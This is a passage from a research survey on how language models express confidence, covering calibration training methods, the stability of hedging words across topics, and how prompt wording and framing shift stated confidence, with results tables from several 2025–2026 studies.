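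When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip its written analysis of what could be wrong, its average ECE on the unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. When they prompted the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning.

### Teaching a model to state what a probe reads

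*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept ordinary fine-tuning but changed the source of the confidence targets. Its method, Probe-SD, trains a probe to predict correctness from the model's hidden state just before it writes its answer. The model then answers each training question 20 times, and the probe scores every reply. A program replaces the confidence stated in each reply with the probe's score, and a second language model discards replies whose wording clashes with the new number. Fine-tuning on the remaining replies teaches the model to write such numbers itself, so users don't need access to its hidden states.

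Probe-SD trains a model to adjust its stated confidence without correcting its answers. For example, when asked which UK city was the first to become a European City of Culture, in 1990, Qwen3-14B answered "York" with 85% confidence. The right answer was Glasgow. The probe estimated a 66.5% chance that "York" was correct, so the training example kept the wrong answer and replaced "85" with "66" (the published score is rounded).

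All the training questions came from TriviaQA. The unfamiliar questions came from three other factual sets: EntityQuestions, NQ-open and a checked version of SimpleQA. The table compares ways of producing Qwen3-14B's stated confidence, including ConfTuner, the method from the previous section that trains the confidence tokens directly.

| Method | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier, other sets |
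|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Original percentages, rescaled to fit TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Fine-tuned on measured success rates | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Probe-SD, one target per question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

Rescaling worked almost perfectly on TriviaQA but poorly on the other datasets. It applies one fixed correction for overconfidence, such as turning every "95%" into "75%". Accuracy was 73% on TriviaQA but averaged only 26% on the other datasets, which needed a much larger correction.

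ConfTuner had the best AUROC and Brier score on the unfamiliar sets, so Probe-SD's lower ECE does not make it better overall. But Probe-SD was more consistent within a reply. Among replies that stated a confidence both during the reasoning and at the end, the two figures differed by more than 20 points in 28.0% of ConfTuner's replies and 0.1% of Probe-SD's.

Each target based on measured success rates was the share of the model's sampled answers to a question that were right. Surprisingly, the model trained on these targets was worse calibrated, even on TriviaQA, although they estimated its chance of success more accurately than the probe's targets did.

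To find out why, Xi and colleagues built two hybrid sets of targets. The first kept the order given by measured success rates but used the probe's values, and ECE on the unfamiliar sets stayed at 0.233. The second kept the probe's order but used the measured values, and ECE fell to 0.145. Most of the improvement therefore came from the probe's ranking of the training answers. A likely reason is that the probe uses only information in the model's hidden state, so the model can learn to reproduce that ranking on new questions. Success rates also vary for reasons that the hidden state doesn't capture, and the model can only memorize those question by question.

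This is some of the best evidence that training can connect stated confidence to an internal signal. The test was fairly undemanding, though, since every question compared asked for a short fact. Xi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested it on the harder MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options. The trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.023 on MMLU and 0.058 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.085 and 0.127 for the original model.

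Probe-SD can't correct errors that the probe misses. When the model chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average confidence was 67%, and every other source of confidence also stayed between 65% and 89%. After training on trivia, the probe still ranked answers usefully on mathematics, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

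In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained on mathematics and tested on factual questions. The model states its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the training target is its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is right, and the target is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The scores below use only the second estimate.

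They trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers, and trained an RLCR model under the same conditions. All figures are expected calibration error (ECE).

| Test set | 7B: before | 7B: RLCR | 7B: CALIBER | 30B: before | 30B: RLCR | 30B: CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (same type as training) | 0.208 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
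| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

The larger model's results on GPQA and TriviaQA are impressive. Training only on mathematics raised its AUROC on trivia from 0.597 to 0.857, so it learned to do much more than lower its average confidence. The smaller model's result on GPQA is weaker by AUROC and Brier score than by ECE. Its AUROC was 0.585, and its Brier score of 0.246 was worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by always stating a confidence of 38%, its actual accuracy.

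Both models answered only about 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and were still far too confident, with ECEs of 0.296 and 0.399. The smaller model's Brier score was 0.163, whereas always stating 5% confidence would have scored 0.048. For the larger model, a rival method that blends the two kinds of target had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER (0.374 compared with 0.399) but was worse at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.599 compared with 0.673. Averaging SimpleQA with the other sets would hide that CALIBER succeeded on them and failed here.

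Finlay and colleagues tested whether each estimate needs its own kind of target by swapping the two targets. On mathematics, the swapped 7B model had a slightly lower ECE than the normal one, 0.024 compared with 0.028. It did clearly worse on unfamiliar questions, with an ECE of 0.123 on GPQA, 0.128 on TriviaQA and 0.529 on SimpleQA. A developer who tested only on mathematics would have had little reason to choose the normal model, even though it transferred better.

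The gain seems to depend on matching each training target to the position where the model states its confidence, rather than on one target being better everywhere. Among models that stated confidence only once, after answering, training on success rates gave the lower ECE in three of the six comparisons on unfamiliar sets, and training on individual correctness did so in the other three.

### A training set with too little doubt

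Training can fail even within the original domain. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) registered a plan and success criteria before fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that gave nearly the maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and used the number of right answers to set a confidence target between 5% and 95% for each question.

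The training plan kept only questions on which the model's most frequent answer was right, to avoid training it on false statements. Training lowered AUROC on new trivia questions from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed 893 questions, mostly ones that the model never got right, so nearly all the remaining confidence targets were high and the model had almost no examples of when to express low confidence.

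Cacioli then restored the missing questions, a change outside the registered plan, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain depended on matching the right target to each question. But the model trained on unshuffled targets learned only a crude signal, almost always writing "5%" or "95%". It was right 22.3% of the time when it wrote "5%" and 77.1% when it wrote "95%", which implies an ECE of about 0.18 even on trivia. Its accuracy remained 7.5 points below the original model's.

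On MMLU, which was not used in training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but this is hard to interpret because the models formatted their answers differently, and the control model gave a readable answer to only 66 of the 498 questions. The evidence that the improvement carries over is therefore much stronger for new trivia questions than for a new kind of test.

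### Difficulty, subject, format and language

Moving a model to a new test set usually changes several things at once, and averages over many test sets don't show which change harmed its calibration.

**Difficulty.** The RLCR and CALIBER models were most overconfident on SimpleQA, the hardest set. Models without specialized confidence training show a similar pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a 2026 preregistered study of 11 popular models, found overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on the easiest ones. Any signal that only partly reflects difficulty will produce this pattern, because it keeps confidence too close to the average. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue for controlling for accuracy when comparing models' calibration. Comparisons between test sets need the same control.

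Damani and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between subjects at equal difficulty. The RLCR model got 44% of the HotpotQA questions with missing evidence right, 45% of MATH-500 and 42% of GPQA, with ECEs of 0.08, 0.19 and 0.16 respectively. A change of subject therefore seems to worsen calibration even when accuracy stays about the same, though less than the extreme difficulty of SimpleQA does. On GPQA, the model also lost most of its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55.

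*Confidence is Not Universal*, by Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), divides tasks into two families in which confidence has different meanings: reasoning, and retrieving or copying information. Calibration training on some reasoning tasks carried over to others, often improving calibration without harming accuracy, but no single form of training worked across both families.

CALIBER's success on trivia after training on mathematics is evidence against a strict barrier between reasoning and recall. This result may still be compatible with Jang and colleagues' finding. CALIBER used reinforcement learning and an estimate made before reasoning, while Jang and colleagues fine-tuned models on measured success rates, the kind of target that transferred poorly in Xi and colleagues' comparison. The starting models may matter too. At most, these results support the conclusion that transfer between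 families is possible for some methods.

The RLCR model was about as accurate on TriviaQA, where it was given no supporting paragraphs, as on HotpotQA with complete evidence, and its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.06. A different change of format caused much more trouble for a version that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics after briefly fine-tuning it on written analyses of uncertainty. On unfamiliar questions, this version often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an apparently random number in the answer space.

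Its accuracy on those sets was 43.8%. Adding a prompt line that warned against arbitrary numbers raised accuracy to 49.8%, so part of the apparent forgetting was a formatting habit. ECE also rose, from 0.18 to 0.21.

The question sets in these experiments are in English, so the results don't show whether a model that learns to state its confidence in English stays calibrated when a user writes in Hindi or Swahili. The model may be more or less accurate in another language, and the ways of expressing doubt may also be unfamiliar to it.

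### When later training changes the model

Further training can make a model's stated confidence inaccurate even if the questions stay the same. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and has learned to write "40%". If further training raises its accuracy to 63% and it still writes "40%", it is underconfident by 23 percentage points. Correctness-only training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA by about this much, from 39.7% to 63.0%.

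Training for correctness tends to push confidence upward. Finlay and colleagues compared their two models before and after such training on mathematics and found that ECE rose for both on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The 30B model's ECE on GPQA rose from 0.248 to 0.400 even though its accuracy improved from 54% to 60%, so confidence rose faster than accuracy. Its AUROC fell from 0.626 to 0.503, so its confidence percentages no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

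*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same contrast between training methods for Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and DPO, which trains directly on preferred and rejected replies, both made its confidence less reliable. To fix this, the paper proposes another round of fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, using the model's own outputs.

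These results make it likely that later training can undo calibration, but they don't measure how quickly. Damani and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues applied correctness-only training to models that had not been trained for calibration. A direct test would calibrate a model, train it further for correctness alone, and then score its confidence again on the original questions.

Calibrating a model after training it only for correctness may not fully repair its confidence estimates. Damani and colleagues rewarded their correctness-trained HotpotQA model for calibration in a second stage that did not train its reasoning or answers. Average ECE on the six unfamiliar sets fell from 0.46 to 0.25, close to the 0.21 of the model trained for both goals together. AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.57, compared with 0.68 for joint training. The second stage brought the model's average confidence closer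 to its accuracy but did much less to help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

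## Whether hedging words keep their meaning across topics

A model could use "probably" for near-certain answers on one topic and for 50-50 guesses on another, whereas a stated confidence of 70% is the same number on every topic. Users rarely ask a chat assistant for a percentage, so hedges are often the only sign of doubt they get. Most studies of this problem test general chat models rather than models trained specifically to hedge.

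### Comparing wording with repeated answers

The faithfulness formula introduced earlier compares how decisive a claim sounds with how consistently the model repeats it. Suppose a model writes, "Barack Obama is an American politician. I think he was born in 1961." A reader would take the first claim as certain and might give the second a 70% chance of being true, so their decisiveness scores are 1 and 0.7. When the researcher asks the same question 20 more times, all 20 new answers include the claim that Obama is a politician, but nine give another birth year, so the model's internal confidence is 1 for the first claim and 0.55 for the second. The gaps are 0 and 0.15, and the reply's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap, or 1 − 0.15/2 = 0.925. If the model had left out "I think", the second gap would be 0.45 and the score 0.775.

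A simple average of these scores overrates models that usually repeat the same answer, because they can always sound certain and still have small gaps. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore sort the answers into ten groups by internal confidence and give each group equal weight. Researchers call the result cMFG, for "conditional mean faithful generation". A model that never hedges scores about 0.5. The five GPT and Gemini models tested in 2024 scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when asked questions without any instruction to hedge. When told to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, but only 0.59 on questions that people had typed into a search engine. Yona, Geva and Matias put the leading models of 2026 at 0.5 to 0.7.

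The 0.5 baseline is easy to beat without conveying any information. If a model words every claim with the same decisiveness d, and its answers cover all levels of internal confidence, its score is about

cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] ÷ 2

This score is 0.5 when d is 1, 0.71 when d is 0.7 (a common reading of "probably") and 0.75 when d is 0.5. A model that put "probably" in front of every claim would therefore match Gemini Ultra's best score, even though its hedges wouldn't help readers tell which claims to trust. A model can have a higher cMFG because it places its hedges better or only because it hedges more. The correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence helps separate the two, and Yona, Aharoni and Geva found it weak even in two of their best cases.

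### Asking models to hedge

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) ran the same kind of test on 16 models and ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, science and commonsense questions. Without any request to hedge, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and many answers contained no hedge at all. Four short requests for uncertainty were then tried, but even with the best one chosen separately for each dataset, the averages rose only to between 0.50 and 0.62. No wording was best for every model.

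Another test was whether models hedged more on the datasets where their answers were less consistent. Only two of the 16 models showed a statistically significant correlation between average decisiveness and average internal confidence.

Twelve strategies more elaborate than the plain request, such as worked examples and step-by-step instructions, raised a model's average score by at most about 0.08. Two existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy seemed to lower scores sharply, to between 0.10 and 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for the plain request. The size of that drop is hard to interpret because some of the ten confidence groups must have been empty for the lowest scores. When answers fall in all ten groups, no wording can score below about 0.2.

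The study's own prompts worked better. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, described the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and included examples of hedging language. On PopQA, this raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. Across the study, faithfulness improved by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the new replies to those from a plain request 83% of the time.

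Between half and three quarters of the gain on PopQA remained when the researchers kept the hedging examples but removed the claim about self-awareness. None of the PopQA averages exceeded 0.75, which a model would score by using the same middling hedge on every answer. The prompts clearly make models hedge more, and people like the result, but cMFG alone can't show that the models hedge the right claims.

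Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, are more optimistic about simply asking a model to hedge. They used a small model trained on human ratings to convert each reply into a confidence score, then compared the scores with accuracy, not with the answering model's internal confidence. On SimpleQA, a request to hedge when uncertain raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82 and cut its ECE from 0.54 to 0.20. GPT-5's AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. Refusals count as zero confidence in these AUROCs, so part of Claude's improvement may come from declining questions rather than hedging better.

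### The accuracy behind each word

These scores are based on how a human reader would interpret hedges. A model could instead give hedges its own meanings, such as using "perhaps" for answers that are 90% likely to be right. People would misread these hedges at first, but a developer could measure once how often answers with each hedge are right, then translate the hedges accordingly. This would work only if each hedge kept the same meaning from topic to topic.

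Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, using seven models and seven datasets that included medical, legal, mathematical and commonsense questions. They gave each hedge a value equal to the accuracy of the answers containing it. If a model wrote "fairly certain" in 100 answers and 80 were right, the phrase had a value of 80% for that model on that dataset. They then used these values as confidence scores for new questions.

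Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 8.2% on new questions from the same dataset, about half the 16.6% from asking the models for a number. When the hedges' values came from a different dataset, the average error rose to 17.7%. It rose from 8.6% to 11.8% for GPT-4o and from 10.6% to 24.8% for Mistral-7B. The order of the hedges also changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21.

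How often answers with a given hedge were correct depended heavily on how hard the dataset was. The correlation between a hedge's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy on the dataset averaged 0.76. The model kept using the same hedges when it was wrong more often, much as a trained model's percentages can stay near the middle while its accuracy falls.

A hedging word can accompany more errors in one topic than in another even if the model uses it the same way in both. Suppose a model writes "probably" whenever its internal confidence is 70%. If that confidence is accurate on commonsense questions but far too high on legal ones, answers marked "probably" will be wrong more often in law. To find out whether the word's meaning has shifted, researchers have to compare its use with the model's internal confidence.

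### The internal confidence behind each word

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, made that comparison for 13 models and 11 datasets. They told each model to answer in a few sentences and to hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence. For each sentence they sampled 20 more answers and had a second model judge whether each was consistent with it. The share of consistent answers, with unclear cases counting half, was the sentence's internal confidence. A hedge's value was the average over all the sentences containing it:

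value of hedge = (sum of internal confidence in sentences with the hedge) ÷ (number of such sentences)

Liu and Cohan put sentences without a hedge in their own category. They left out sentences with more than one hedge and phrases that a model used fewer than ten times.

They then used the values to predict internal confidence in new sentences. The error is the average distance between a hedge's value and the internal confidence of each sentence containing it, with every hedge counting equally. For all 13 models, the error was larger when the values came from another dataset, rising on average from 0.12 to 0.20. The last two columns of the table show how closely the order of the hedges matched between datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

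| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Order, unhedged sentences included | Order, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
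| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Larger models within a family often had smaller errors. Across datasets, the error fell from 0.26 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.13 for the largest. However, GPT-5's error was larger than GPT-5-mini's.

Most of the apparent stability in the order of the hedges comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a rank correlation of 0.86, which suggests that a phrase expressing more confidence than another on trivia also does so on science. But this figure counts "no hedge" as one of the phrases. If a model used four hedges in a completely random order from one dataset to the next, but was always most consistent when it didn't hedge, the rank correlation for the five categories would still average 0.5, because "no hedge" would always rank first. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the correlation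 fell to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and also fell for ten other models.

Even that difference isn't dependable. In GPT-5's answers to SciQ, a set of science exam questions, unhedged sentences had an average internal confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for sentences containing "most likely".

The hedges-only figures probably make the order of the hedging words look worse than it is, because two near-synonyms can swap places without misleading anyone. The detailed values for Qwen3-32B show such swaps and a more serious problem.

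| Hedge | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | PopQA (people and works) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | MMLU (exam questions) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

This model used "probably" and "likely" almost interchangeably. Its "probably" answers were more consistent than its "possibly" answers on all 11 datasets, so the two words kept a sensible rough order within each dataset. That order did not hold across datasets. Answers marked "possibly" on a science exam were far more consistent (0.86) than answers marked "probably" on an obscure fact (0.58). The consistency of "probably" answers differed by up to 0.38 between datasets, whereas the typical gap between "probably" and "possibly" on the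 same dataset was about 0.09.

Near-equal probabilities for two phrases are harder to excuse when readers would take one phrase to be clearly more confident. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), GPT-4o's mean probability on SciQ was slightly lower for "almost certain" (0.677) than for "I think" (0.710).

### Other explanations for the shift

The average internal confidence behind a hedging word can differ between topics even if the model follows a fixed rule. For example, a model might write "probably" whenever its internal confidence is between 50% and 90%. If most of those cases were near 55% on a hard topic and near 85% on an easy one, the averages would differ by about 30 points. Liu and Cohan's results fit this account fairly well. For eight of the 13 models, the internal confidence behind a hedge rose with the model's accuracy on the dataset, with a correlation of 0.6 or more.

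But a single rule for Qwen3-32B's use of "probably" would have to cover roughly 40% to 100%, because the word averaged 0.58 on SimpleQA, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and 0.96 on SciQ. Whether the model changes its rule or follows a very broad one, a reader who doesn't know how hard the topic is for the model learns little from the word.

Hedges may also look alike because the model's internal confidence varies little. The averages for Gemini 3.1 Pro's hedges had a standard deviation of only 8% of their mean. If nearly all its answers are consistent, any word will predict internal confidence well, which may explain its small errors in the first table. Liu and Cohan reply that internal confidence on each dataset generally ranged from 0 to 1, but the range would be just as wide if 95 answers in 100 were fully consistent and the rest were scattered. A fairer test would compare predictions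 based on each hedge with predictions based only on the dataset's average confidence, to see how much the words add.

The measure of internal confidence is also imperfect, because repeated samples can agree on a wrong answer. Hedging that answer would then lower the faithfulness score, even though the hedge would help the user.

Another weakness is that, whereas Yona, Aharoni and Geva first extract the bare claim from a reply, Liu and Cohan's judge is given the whole sentence, including the hedge. A heavily hedged sentence is hard to contradict. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was uncertain that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, and this sentence received an internal confidence of 1.00. Other samples could have named different cities without contradicting it. If this happens often, it inflates the values of the weakest hedges and makes all the words look more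 alike than they are.

The limit of one hedge per sentence probably matters less than the request to hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed the limit for three models, the average was still only about 1.0 to 1.4 hedges per sentence, whereas models that aren't asked to hedge often write no hedges.

The same study adds to the doubts about prompts that claim self-awareness. Liu and Cohan tried one such prompt on four models, and the hedges became harder to tell apart in all four. The spread of the hedges' values fell from 29% of the mean to 13% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 22% to 15% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error across datasets stayed the same for one model and rose slightly for the other three. These results are consistent with such prompts raising cMFG partly by spreading moderate hedges more evenly. However, the prompt was shorter than the best *MetaFaith* prompts and lacked their examples of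 hedging language.

### Hedges in long written reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of words before they answer, and this text is full of phrases such as "maybe" and "wait". Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary chat models with versions of the same models fine-tuned on reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89 when estimated from hidden states and from 0.74 to 0.79 when estimated from token probabilities. Qwen2.5-7B's decisiveness fell similarly, from 0.96 to 0.58, while its internal confidence stayed high on one estimate and fell somewhat on the other.

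The fine-tuned models had apparently learned to write in a hesitant style, much as the model trained on Classical Chinese seems to have picked up conventional professions of ignorance. But a model may write "maybe" in the middle of a calculation only to introduce an option it is about to check, not to tell the user how far to trust the result.

The link between wording and internal confidence also varied with the subject. QwQ-32B's reasoning was much more decisive on olympiad mathematics (0.75) than on MuSR, a set of multistep reasoning problems (0.54). Hidden states and token probabilities also indicated higher confidence on the mathematics, consistent with the more decisive wording. Repeated sampling, however, gave nearly the same confidence for both (0.79 and 0.81). Gani and colleagues made this last estimate by keeping all the earlier steps fixed and resampling only the next one. A step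 can look certain under this method because the preceding text allows few alternatives, even if the model might have reasoned differently from the start.

Prompts that described the reasoning models as self-aware made them more accurate but, on average, barely changed their faithfulness. Gains from prompting ordinary chat models therefore don't necessarily carry over to reasoning models.

### Models trained to hedge

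Tao and colleagues also trained a model to hedge without being asked. They sampled ten answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 200 SimpleQA questions and assigned one of five confidence levels based on how much the answers agreed. Four commercial models then wrote sentences expressing the correct answer at each level. Fine-tuning on 8,000 of these examples taught Qwen3-8B to match its wording to how consistent its answers were.

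On other SimpleQA questions, AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58, while ECE barely moved, from 0.78 to 0.76. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from search-engine users, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. The hedges therefore became more informative on a dataset the model had not trained on, and improved more there than on SimpleQA. Both datasets contain short factual questions, so this is a fairly small change of topic. Neither score measures whether individual hedging words kept the same meaning.

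Other researchers train models directly for faithfulness. Examples include Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a fine-tuning method from Eikema and others (2025), and *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026). Measuring a model's internal confidence when it uses each hedge, on several topics before and after such training, would show whether the training makes the hedges' meanings more consistent across topics or only makes hedges more frequent.

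A developer can also replace the model's own hedges. The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites a finished reply so that its hedges match a separate confidence estimate, and it improved calibration and faithfulness more than prompting did. "Probably" could then mean the same probability on every topic, but it would still mislead readers wherever the estimate was wrong.

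## Changing the prompt: wording, framing, personas and automated attacks

For the same question, a user might write "answer the question", ask the assistant to reply as an expert, or paste in an answer from elsewhere and ask how likely it is to be right. If the facts and the answer stay the same, the model's stated confidence should too, unless the new prompt makes the model less certain. Researchers have mostly tested this on general chat models, not on models trained for calibration.

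### Rewording the instructions

Small changes of wording make little difference. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, wrote ten versions of the instructions for a set of factual questions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and gave them to 11 models, including GPT-4o. The questions themselves stayed the same. For each question, they kept the replies that gave the same answer as the first version and measured how much confidence varied among them:

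robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of confidence across prompts

Stated confidence scored 0.99 on SciQ and 0.98 on PopQA, so it typically moved by only one or two percentage points.

These scores look better than they are. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so the score can't fall below 0.5. In a simulation, confidence that jumped at random between 0% and 100% still scored 0.72 on a companion measure with the same formula. A model that always writes "95%" gets a perfect 1. On PopQA, the stated percentages were steady but badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.61.

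Xia and colleagues then kept the prompt fixed and changed the answer. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the model's confidence in the most common answer with its confidence in the rarest. Stated confidence differed by only 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, after subtracting the usual variation within the most common answer's group. A model that was 90% confident in its usual answer would typically state a confidence within a few points of 90% for a different answer to the same question.

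Some pairs deserve similar percentages because both answers are wrong. But the researchers also asked the models whether each answer was true and measured the probability of the word "True". This separated the same answers better, with a difference of 0.18 on SciQ and 0.25 on PopQA. The models apparently had information about the answers that their written percentages did not convey.

Ordinary calibration tests can miss this problem. In the simulation, an estimator that used the difficulty of each question but not the answer had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Calibration training can reward a similar shortcut, in which a model learns which questions are hard without learning to judge its answers.

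### Changing how confidence is requested

Larger changes to the request can greatly change stated confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave GPT-4o 100 SimpleQA questions in groups of ten. When it answered each group and then estimated how many answers were right, its average estimate was 78%. When a separate prompt asked only how many it could answer correctly, the average was 25%. Accuracy was 36% in both cases, so ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.06.

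On 100 easier questions from NQ-Open, GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and the two requests gave similar estimates, 78% and 75%, so asking for the estimate separately didn't simply lower every estimate. But it did cause underconfidence on some easy multiple-choice questions. Llama-3-70B got about 90% of the college biology questions right under both requests, but its ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.17. Users also can't tell from an estimate for a group of ten answers which ones to trust.

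Calibration also depends on the response scale. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open chat models to rate their confidence in every option of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. With the usual chat format, the average ECE was 0.61 when the models wrote percentages, 0.50 when they chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", and 0.29 when the researchers used the probability of the word "True". These errors are large partly because three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that gives high confidence to every option scores very badly.

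Formatting that users don't see can also affect calibration. Chat systems wrap each message in markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Adding these markers raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B's percentages from 0.21 to 0.41. The error also rose for most of the other models, but it fell from 0.65 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

Estimates of internal confidence have the same weakness, which complicates any claim about faithfulness. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. This probability averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability.

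If a model had written "75%" next to such an answer, that figure would look greatly exaggerated compared with its internal confidence after the bare question, but almost perfectly faithful compared with its internal confidence after the original prompt. The ranking of the answers also changed, with the AUROC of the token probabilities rising from 0.57 to 0.76, while that of the stated percentages was 0.70. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, there was a switch in whether the token probabilities or the stated percentages looked better calibrated. Most of the shift came from the instructions, and very little from where the answer started.

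### Rating a supplied answer

People often ask an assistant to check an answer that came from elsewhere. Kim and Kang simulated this by inserting an answer where the model's own guess would go and having the model write only the probability. They did not say who had written the answer.

The right answer received only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. It received more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, the right answer won 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The models had difficulty with wrong answers that sounded right, but they gave an answer to a completely different question only 18% confidence on average.

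How an answer was written affected the models' confidence more than whether it was correct. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and models gave the standard form 11 points more confidence than the first alternative listed, although both were correct. The standard form matched the models' own wording in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer and about as much as the right one. These results suggest that confidence partly reflects how familiar an answer looks.

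Crediting the answer to the model raises confidence further. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's message. They tested GPT-5.2 separately as an example of a commercial model. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the option appeared in the assistant's turn.

| Model | Written percentage | Phrase from a seven-step scale |
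|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 8 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 20 | 42 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 35 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 12 | 27 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 32 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 22 |

The effect also appeared, usually more weakly, on questions without listed options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call it an ownership bias and argue that it runs counter to sycophancy, which would lead a model to favor the user's answer. But the user in their prompts only presents a question "with answer" and asks how likely that answer is to be right, without endorsing it, so there is no user opinion for the model to favor.

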